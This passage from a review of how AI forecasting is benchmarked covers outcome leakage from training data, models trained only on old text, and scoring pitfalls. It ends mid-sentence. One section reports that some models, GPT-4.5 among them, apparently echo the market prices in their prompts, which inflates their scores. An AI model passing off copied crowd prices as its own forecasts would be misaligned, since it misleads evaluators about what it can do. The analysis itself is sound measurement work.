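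The formula doesn't cover leaks that mislead, such as a false report that a model picked up in training. It also applies only to the Brier score. For programming problems, where an answer either works or doesn't, Zhang and Stadie model the gain as *w*(1 − *p*₀), with *p*₀ the chance of success without leakage. Under this model, half as much leakage gives half the gain.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

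A model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the training cutoff. If the average Brier score is 0.14 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 on those that resolved just after, the jump of 0.05 is probably due to leakage. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that without leakage the score would not jump at that date, as it could if the benchmark started to include harder questions then.

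The method requires an accurate cutoff date for each model. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before its stated cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra has a cutoff of September 2025 for its general training data and May 2026 for its later training data. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, in the documents it examined. Zhang and Stadie use stated cutoffs for models from both companies, but acknowledge that the documentation for Kimi-K2.6 is less precise.

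Even with the right cutoff date, the jump may be smaller than the effect of leakage. People take time to write about an event, and developers take time to collect what they write, so a model's training data may contain little about outcomes from just before its cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) found that some models' scores began to fall before the cutoff, probably for this reason. Some outcomes are also practically certain before they are official, such as the result of an election with decisive polls. A model can legitimately forecast these well just after its cutoff, which makes the jump smaller still.

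A jump also measures leakage only around the cutoff. To correct the whole score, a researcher has to extend the leak-free trend after the cutoff back into the years before it. Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, but the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and period they used, so they did not apply it.

### Comparing with a clean model

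*Difference-in-differences* uses a second model, the control, whose cutoff is earlier than all the test questions. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.06 worse after its cutoff than before, and the control's score is 0.04 worse on the same questions. The control's training data contains none of the outcomes, so its decline must have other causes, such as recency or harder questions. If these affected both models equally, the inflation is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. This estimate covers all the questions from before the cutoff, so adding it to the backtest's Brier score gives a corrected score.

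The control doesn't have to forecast as well as the tested model, but its performance without leakage has to change by the same amount as the tested model's. An old, weak model may have so little information about any of the questions that recency hardly affects its scores. The comparison then counts the effect of recency on the tested model as leakage. A control whose knowledge becomes outdated faster than the tested model's makes the comparison underestimate leakage.

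A good control model is hard to find. To be free of leakage, its training cutoff must fall before the first question resolved, so its knowledge is already growing out of date while the tested model's is still current. Zhang and Stadie can check whether two models' scores change at the same rate on questions from after both cutoffs, but not on the earlier questions, where the check matters most.

Researchers who train their own models can get a closer match. *DatedGPT* (2026) used versions of one small model with different training cutoffs to pick shares from news headlines. Shares picked by versions trained only on text from before each year's headlines returned an average of 0.283%, while those the latest version picked from the same headlines returned 0.330%. The difference measures the inflation from leakage if the latest version isn't better for other reasons. Outside researchers can't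 retrain a commercial model this way.

### Rewording the questions

A third method is to ask each question in several wordings, average the forecasts to cancel out the effects of wording, and check whether the forecasts *P* correlate with the remaining errors *Y* − *P*. This method needs no cutoff date or second model.

Suppose that a model without a leak would give every event in a set a 50% chance, and that a leak moves each forecast halfway towards the outcome. The model then gives 75% to the events that happen and 25% to those that don't. It looks underconfident, because every event it gives 75% happens. Its errors (outcome minus forecast) are positive for the high forecasts and negative for the low ones, so the covariance between forecast and error is positive. For a well-calibrated forecaster without a leak, that covariance is zero.

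But the covariance is also zero for a model that remembers every answer, because it makes no errors. Language models also tend to be overconfident, which makes the covariance negative and can hide a leak. Researchers therefore have to correct the model's calibration first, using questions that can't have leaked. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on real forecasts, the result was significant with one standard correction but not with another.

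They therefore use the method only to detect leakage. The same limit applies to the claim-by-claim checks of Zhang and colleagues and to the recall test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. In that study, forecasts of companies' investment based on earnings calls were about 12% more strongly linked to the real figures when the model's recall was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that the model remembered outcomes, but it doesn't give a corrected score.

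### Planting leaks on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leaks of known size. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (words and parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about real forecasting questions. One copy saw reports that stated the outcomes, and the other saw the same reports with the outcomes removed. All the questions had resolved before April 2026, which served as an artificial cutoff. For each of 988 questions, they randomly chose whether to include the report 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

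The copy that had read the outcomes had better Brier scores, and its advantage grew with the number of reports. The difference was not significant with no reports, and the advantage was about 0.01 with one, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 reports, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overstated the advantage on the hardest questions, where the model moved a smaller fraction of the way towards the outcome.

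The clean copy may still have contained hints of the outcomes, as court judgments do after removal, because the language model that wrote the reports had access to the outcomes. A second language model checked that it couldn't answer the questions from the cleaned reports, but that check wouldn't catch faint hints. If any remained, the true inflation was larger than the difference in scores between the copies.

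The jump method detected the leak but overstated its effect. The jump was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one, while the average inflation per question was 0.024. The overstatement arose partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the leaky copy learned to predict "no" more often. This did little harm before the artificial cutoff, where most answers were "no" anyway, but worsened the scores on questions after the cutoff. Using the jump to correct the backtest would have changed the score by about twice the right amount.

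This experiment didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is separating leakage from recency. The simple before-and-after gap was 0.053 for the leaky copy and 0.001 for the clean one, so the usual check would have classified both correctly. Zhang and Stadie tested the jump method against recency in a computer simulation. When the simulated model's knowledge faded smoothly and nothing leaked, the method found no jump, but they had built the simulation to satisfy the method's main assumption.

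### Results for commercial and open models

The method works on programming problems, where other researchers had already documented contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about nine percentage points more problems from just before their cutoffs than from just after, relative to control models with later cutoffs. Neither had a significant jump at the other dates tested. The results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5 had a large jump in the wrong direction, probably because the control models improved on later problems and GPT-5 did not.

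For forecasting, Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs as controls, and found no significant ones. They also compared five models with GPT-5 on questions from before and after July 2025. The last column gives the smallest inflation that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after comparison with GPT-5 | Smallest detectable inflation |
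|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 is an imperfect control for them. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3.5's adjusted gap rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as one would expect from a weak control.

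July 2025 was also not the real cutoff of the main model, Qwen3.5, whose developer gives the cutoff only as 2026. The model may have memorized outcomes from both sides of the July 2025 boundary. If leakage inflated its scores equally on both sides, comparing them would not reveal the leakage.

The one positive result for forecasting came when Zhang and Stadie instead compared GPT-5.5's backtest with live forecasts by two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. These forecasts, kept by ForecastBench, can't contain outcomes from training because the models made them in live tests. GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

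This is good but not conclusive evidence of leakage. It relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Similar comparisons at dates where no model had a cutoff also produced jumps, of up to 0.048. Some of these were statistically significant, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty. The earlier comparison, with models from other companies, gave GPT-5.5 a jump of only 0.034. But those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized the same outcomes, in which case the jump would understate the leakage. Zhang and Stadie report a sign of leakage at the cutoff but don't use it to correct GPT-5.5's score.

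The negative results don't rule out small leaks, because the smallest detectable inflation across both sets of tests was between 0.046 and 0.111. The leak that Zhang and Stadie planted inflated scores by 0.024 on average, too little for any of these tests to detect reliably. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd by 0.03, so a leak could erase a gap of that size and still go unnoticed.

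## Can models trained only on old text give a clean test of foresight?

Since the available checks can miss leaks that matter, some researchers try to prevent training leakage instead of measuring it. They train a model from scratch using only text from before a chosen date. The training data then contains no reports of later events, so every later year can serve as a test.

*Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early series of such models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which go back to 1999, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presented much larger models for recent years. Three projects have built models for the early twentieth century: Ranke-4B, from Zurich; TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick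 and colleagues, 2026); and talkie-1930, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The details of Time Machine GPT and Ranke-4B in the table come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish text from before 1918.

| Models | Text ends in | Parameters (weights) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | each year, 2011–2022 | about 124 million | Wikipedia and news |
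| ChronoBERT, ChronoGPT | each year, 1999–2024 | 149 and 124 million | 7 billion tokens up to 1999, 65 billion more by 2024 |
| DatedGPT | each year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens per model |
| Kelly and colleagues' models | each year, 2013–2024 | 1.5 and 4 billion | up to 1 trillion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | several years, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
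| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Recent text is the easiest to date reliably. DatedGPT was trained on web pages labeled with the date a crawler copied them. *DatedGPT* explains that a page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but can't contain anything from after 2015.

### Results in finance

He and colleagues tested whether knowledge of the future helps a model pick shares. For each year from 2008 to 2023, they used the model whose training text ended the year before. The model turned the headlines about each company into a list of numbers representing their meaning. A regression fitted to earlier months then used those numbers to predict the next day's returns. They simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the tenth with the lowest, and scored the results by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided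 by how much returns vary.

ChronoBERT's ratio was 4.80. Llama 3.1, which has more than 50 times as many parameters and a cutoff after the whole test period, reached 4.90, and the difference was not significant. He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task. A model whose training text ended in 1963 reached 3.42, which supports their conclusion because that model had read nothing about the test period. Most of the return must therefore have come from understanding the headlines. The comparison with Llama is less exact because the models differ in design as well as size. ChronoGPT, which generates text as Llama does, scored 4.48, significantly less than Llama.

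*DatedGPT* compared versions of its models on headlines from 2014 to 2024 and found a larger effect. The models labelled each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the Sharpe ratio was 3.20 for versions trained without later text and 3.65 for versions trained with it. The same test on Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models gave 3.37 and 3.52. But when Kelly and colleagues ran their own test, turning news into numbers as He and colleagues had done, the latest version did no better than the versions from each year.

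The results may disagree because the researchers used the models differently. A model judging a single headline can draw on memorized information about that company. A regression can use only patterns that held for many companies in earlier months, so it can't use the memory of one company's jump. But the studies also covered different periods, and Kelly and colleagues predicted monthly returns instead of daily ones, so this is only a plausible explanation.

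### Scoring models on later events

He and colleagues also checked for leaks by having each ChronoBERT model fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given American election. No version correctly named anyone first elected after its cutoff. The 2020 version correctly named Donald Trump as the winner in 2024, but He and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to repeat recent or famous presidents, so a model can be right about the future without leaked information or foresight.

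Levine and colleagues tested talkie-1930 on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured how improbable each description was under the model, in bits per byte (roughly, bits per character). Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoffs of several historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia.

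Levine and colleagues' measurement is a poor test of foresight, though they present it as an early attempt to study how well a model anticipates the future. A description of the moon landing contains words that hardly anyone used in 1930, so the model may give it a low probability because of the wording rather than the event. People also wrote the descriptions long after the events. A better test would pair each real event with an invented one in similar language, as BrainBench does with scientific abstracts, and check whether the model gives the real one the higher probability.

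Another of their experiments avoids the problem of describing the future. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is good evidence that a model can apply an idea in a setting its training text never covered. But the experiment tests learning from examples, and a forecaster of historical events gets no examples from the future.

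### How later text gets into old archives

These tests are clean only if none of the training text was written after the cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date every volume of a periodical by its first. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because its training text included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library's records date to 1789.

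Old books can also contain new text. Levine and colleagues mention modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise anachronisms and filtered their archive with it, but an early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

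Yet when asked about the future, the model expressed doubt that there would be a second world war, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. So a model's answer to one question can show no knowledge of later events even when its answer to another does.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues looked for leaks more systematically by asking models to explain 1,744 events and give their dates. The table shows the percentage of events for which a model gave correct information that was not in the question, as judged by another language model.

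| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, tuned to answer questions | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned to answer questions | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, tuned to answer questions | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (text to 1875) | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The low figures in the last column are encouraging but partly reflect poor recall. TimeCapsuleLLM produced almost nothing about events that its training text legitimately covered, so its perfect score after the cutoff is no evidence that the archive was free of later text. For talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025, and some of these may be lucky guesses because the question described the event.

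Even converting scanned pages to text can leak modern information into the training data. Older transcription software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as much as one trained on human transcription with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to about 70%. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

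### Teaching an old model to answer

After this training, a model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually tune it on examples written by modern people or models, and those examples can bring back the knowledge the developers had excluded.

Levine and colleagues began by training talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model in anachronistic ways. After the process, a smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots.

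Tuning greatly improved talkie's recall of events before the cutoff, from 2.9% to 34.5% by a stricter standard that also required the right year. Leakage by the looser standard also rose, from 0.3% to 0.9%. The tuning may have added knowledge from after the cutoff, or it may only have made leaks already in the archive easier to detect.

*TypewriterLM* and *DatedGPT* use a stricter method. A modern model writes the example answers, but it may use only words from a dated source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects any answer that breaks the rule. This can keep new names and inventions out of the answers, though the modern model still decides how to combine the old words. The restriction needn't make a model worse. In *DatedGPT*, Kelly and colleagues' larger model averaged 44.0% on seven standard tests after being tuned on the paper's own examples,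 compared with 40.3% for the version that Kelly and colleagues had tuned.

### Clean models are weak models

If a model trained on old text fails to foresee something, it may simply be too weak. Kelly and colleagues say researchers must give up "very little" performance to avoid lookahead bias, but their results are less favourable. Their larger model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and school science. Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without a date limit, scored 69.2%, and a Gemma model a quarter of that size scored 58.5%.

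The gap is harder to close for historical models because nobody can produce more old text. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but trained it on text from today's web. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead, so about half of talkie's apparent weakness came from the tests. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing the answers.

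Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far behind the commercial systems of 2026, so its forecasts would not show how well those systems can predict events. Models with a fixed cutoff are more useful for studying how forecasting ability grows with model size, or as controls that help measure leakage in other models.

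### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious use. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*, Free Press Journal). Hassabis calls this the Einstein Test and offers it as a way to recognise artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a broader version that covers other known scientific breakthroughs.

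The 1911 cutoff is well chosen because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory explains, so a system could check a new theory against a number already in its training text.

None of the models in the table is suitable. The training text of talkie-1930 covers 15 years in which physicists discussed general relativity. TypewriterLM's cutoff is closer, but scientific papers make up only 0.13% of its text. Its archive is also in English, while Einstein published mainly in German. The training text of a smaller model, described in AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34*, ends just before special relativity, so the model would have to discover that first.

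In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing new explanations when there are few observations. Zahavy's case study is general relativity. If a system derived that theory from text that really ended in 1911, it would be strong evidence against this view, because it would show that a machine can make at least one such invention.

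Success would not show that the system can forecast events. Deriving a theory and estimating the chance of a recession are different skills, and calibration can't be measured from one success. Success would also be weaker evidence of future discoveries than it seems, because the experimenter knows the answer. An experimenter who asks for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity reveals which problem is worth working on and suggests that it has a solution, and nobody in 1911 could be sure of either.

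Later knowledge can also leak in through grading. Between 1912 and 1914, the physicists Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström published rival theories of gravity. Suppose a system produces a thousand candidate theories, including theirs and Einstein's. A grader who picks out Einstein's and declares success has used later knowledge to do part of the system's work. The same problem arises if developers use a modern model to reward promising answers during tuning, because its training data includes which theory survived.

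The system should therefore have to choose its best theory before anyone grades it, for example by calculating which candidate explains Mercury's orbit. Researchers could reduce the hint in the question by setting many problems that were open in 1911, including some that are still unsolved. Even then, they would learn little from a failure unless the system could already do the physics of 1911 well.

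## What can mislead in a forecasting test even when nothing leaks?

A live test rules out outcome leakage, but a good score may still come from someone else's forecasts, a lucky bet, unusual questions or a badly chosen scoring rule.

### Copying the crowd

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. On its main leaderboard, models also receive the market price for each of these questions, which is the crowd's probability about ten days before forecasts are due. Even without leakage, a model can do nearly as well as the crowd by repeating this price, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

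Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave the exact price. Matching the prices this closely was enough to put it ahead of every other model, including newer ones, on market questions.

Many models that are given market prices would score better if they submitted those prices unchanged. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, examined the model that did best overall in ForecastBench's first study. With access to the prices, that model scored 0.109 on the market questions, where lower is better, while the prices alone scored 0.096. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's own test runs with and without prices, on an index where always answering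 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored about 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, but the prices alone would have scored 70.9.

Withholding the market price may not be enough, because a model can find it through a search or remember it from training. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets from their system's searches, but the searches could still return odds quoted in the news.

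Good forecasters often agree, so a forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying. The human experts on ForecastBench also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. In July 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, complained in *Not So Fast* that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently. Dominus has since found that up to 67% of a leading entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but can't tell how the entry produced them.

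The remedy is to score a system's improvement over the crowd, so that copying the market price scores zero. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) builds a live benchmark around this score. If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the rankings, but it shows which forecasters improved on the market price.

A market price used as a baseline has to date from the same moment as the forecaster's information. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0767 for prices on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 for the older prices in the prompts. A system that looked up the newer price could therefore beat the older one by 0.0076 without any forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* tested models without access to news and compared each one with the last Manifold price before its training cutoff. If nobody had bet by then,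 it used the probability set by the question's creator (50% by default), which is much easier to beat than a crowd's forecast.

A system's forecasts can also contain information that market prices lack and still score worse than the market. Alur and colleagues tested for this by finding the weighted average of their system's forecasts and market prices that best fitted the outcomes. On 322 market questions, each forecast as of five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). The combination, with a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, an improvement that a copy of the market price could not have produced. However, this was a backtest, and leaked information would also improve the combination.

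### Betting on one scenario

Many questions about the same year depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November.

Suppose the Republican and the Democrat are equally likely to win the election, and there are 100 such questions. Each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if the Republican wins and a one-third chance if the Democrat wins. The honest forecast for every question is 50%. Two gamblers treat the election as settled. One assumes the Republican will win and answers 67% to every question, while the other assumes the Democrat will win and answers 33%. The table gives their expected Brier scores.

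| Forecast for every question | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (bets on the Republican) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 50% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 33% (bets on the Democrat) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but with 100 questions comes first only about 4% of the time, because one of the gamblers has an expected score of 0.222 whoever wins the election. Adding more questions about the same year makes it even rarer for the honest forecaster to come first.

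Some contestants have exploited this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was correct. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes another competitor, who modelled what rivals were likely to submit and adjusted their own forecasts to beat them.

Distorting forecasts can improve a forecaster's chance of ranking near the top even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest with 30 ordinary participants and one perfect forecaster, who knew the true odds of every possible answer. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one of them and 17.3% after distorting two. In another simulation,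 with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly.

These results come from simulations and depend on the assumed mix of competitors. Sempere and Lawsen found that the reward for distorting a forecast shrinks as the number of questions grows, but adding questions helps only if they are independent.

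A language model's bias can raise its score by luck, even without a deliberate gamble. If a hundred models have different political biases, the one that ranks first after an election may simply have been biased towards the winner. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current models gain much this way, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with each other.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date. If only the resolution dates differed, the same undecided election could affect every period. Suppose there are eight periods, each dominated by a different 50-50 contest. On the figures in the table, a gambler beats the honest forecaster only by guessing at least seven of the eight contests correctly, which has a 3.5% chance. But among a hundred gamblers who guess independently, at least one will probably do so, so the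 winner still needs a fresh test.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest that contests replace fixed cash prizes for the top few forecasters with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Participants then do best by maximising their expected score.

### What the questions are about

In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and unrest. Each followed one of two templates. One asked whether a country would have more events of some kind, such as riots, in the next 30 days than its monthly average over the past year. The other asked whether it would have more than ten times that average. Other templates asked whether a share price would rise, whether a French weather station would be warmer on a later date, or whether a swimmer would still hold a world record.

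Template questions mostly test whether a forecaster can extend a series of numbers. This is a real skill, but a simple statistical formula may do it well, and it is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether a government will fall or two countries will sign a treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that language models may have an advantage on template questions because they are good at looking up data and base rates. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment in some ways. It now gives the two kinds equal weight and planned to update the template questions in autumn 2026.

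Market questions are skewed too, because they reflect what users like to bet on. Sport accounted for 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in the early version. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considered them nearly settled.

The choice of questions can change which forecaster scores better. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. On their own larger set, which left out sport and weather and included only actively traded questions, the market scored better. Chance may explain part of the reversal, since the first set was small. A benchmark should at least report scores separately by subject and by source of question.

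Forecasters who answered different questions are also hard to compare. ForecastBench's human experts, known as superforecasters for their records in earlier tournaments, answered one set in July 2024, and newer models have answered others. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that this makes the comparison an extrapolation. ForecastBench tries to correct for differences in difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question.

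Dominus checked this correction and found that the average forecaster scored better relative to the market on questions where the market was uncertain, so a forecaster could gain by answering more of those. But the effect was much smaller among strong forecasters, and adjusting for it hardly changed the superforecasters' result.

### What the scores reward

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. The Brier score passes this test. If an event's probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

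*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when *p* = *q*. Accuracy isn't a proper score, because someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects the same accuracy whether they say 60% or 100%.

A proper score can stop being proper when a website averages it over time. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged each person's daily Brier scores over the time a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a year-long question about an event that has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and otherwise won't happen. If it happens, the question closes and the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 74% for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards.

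Sempere and Lawsen propose weighting each question by how long it was open, so that one that closes early counts less. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the problem and used a proper score on its professional platform. Benchmarks with several forecasts per question can have the same problem. For example, Alur and colleagues spaced their five forecast dates between a question's opening and its actual resolution, so a question that closed early still counted in full.

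A forecaster who knows nothing can be better calibrated than one whose forecasts are more useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope, with a separate question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance, which is perfectly calibrated because exactly one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives five favourites 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the favourites wins. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given a 10% chance, or 20%, became pope, but the forecast was far more useful.

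The Brier score ranks these two correctly, at 0.0099 for the uninformative forecaster and 0.0085 for the other. We can see why by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*) for a base rate *b*, here 0.0099 for both forecasters. In this formula, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The uninformative forecaster's calibration error and resolution are both zero. The other forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005, but its resolution improves its score by 0.0019. Merkle and Hartman (2018) warn in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that such formulas suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to contests with many topics.

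The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives little credit for skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to the rest scores 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, rather than the 0.25 earned by answering 50%, scores about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. Yet the first forecaster would be more valuable to an insurer or a government that needs to foresee rare disasters.

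The two forecasters' improvements are closer in size under the logarithmic score. Predicting the rare events perfectly improves the score by 0.20 per question. If the second forecaster is well calibrated and gives each even-odds question a probability of about 82% or 18%, the score on those questions improves by 0.22. Reporting scores separately for rare and common events would show both skills.

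Changing the scale can also mislead. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for an adjusted average Brier score *B*. A reader pointed out that the index isn't a proper scoring rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. The new scale doesn't affect the ranking, because a lower *B* always gives a higher index. But *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that the switch alone moved the institute's projected date for models to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other.

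The index also depends on the questions other forecasters answer, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to everyone's adjusted score before calculating the index. Newer questions were harder, and Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their result relative to the market had not changed.

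### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some questions resolve incorrectly. Polymarket has had several disputed resolutions, and Bosse and colleagues' automated system also resolved some questions incorrectly. These errors lower confident forecasters' scores most. If someone gives an event a 0.1% chance and the answer key wrongly records that it happened, the logarithmic score is −6.9. In a set of 100 questions, this error lowers the average score by 0.07.

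When the answer key contains errors, forecasters also score better on average by being less confident than the evidence justifies. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, an event with a true probability of 1% has a 5.9% chance of being marked "yes", so 5.9% is the best forecast under either score. Paleka and colleagues calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a forecaster improves the expected logarithmic score by never going below 9% or above 91%.

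Researchers can check the answers by hand, but they should choose which ones to check without looking at the forecasts. If they check only the questions on which a good system was confident and wrong, they will correct the errors that lowered its score and leave those that raised it.

### How many questions it takes

Even a sound test needs many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out how many. Let *b* be the crowd's forecast, *p* the system's and *x* the outcome. The system's improvement over the crowd on one question is

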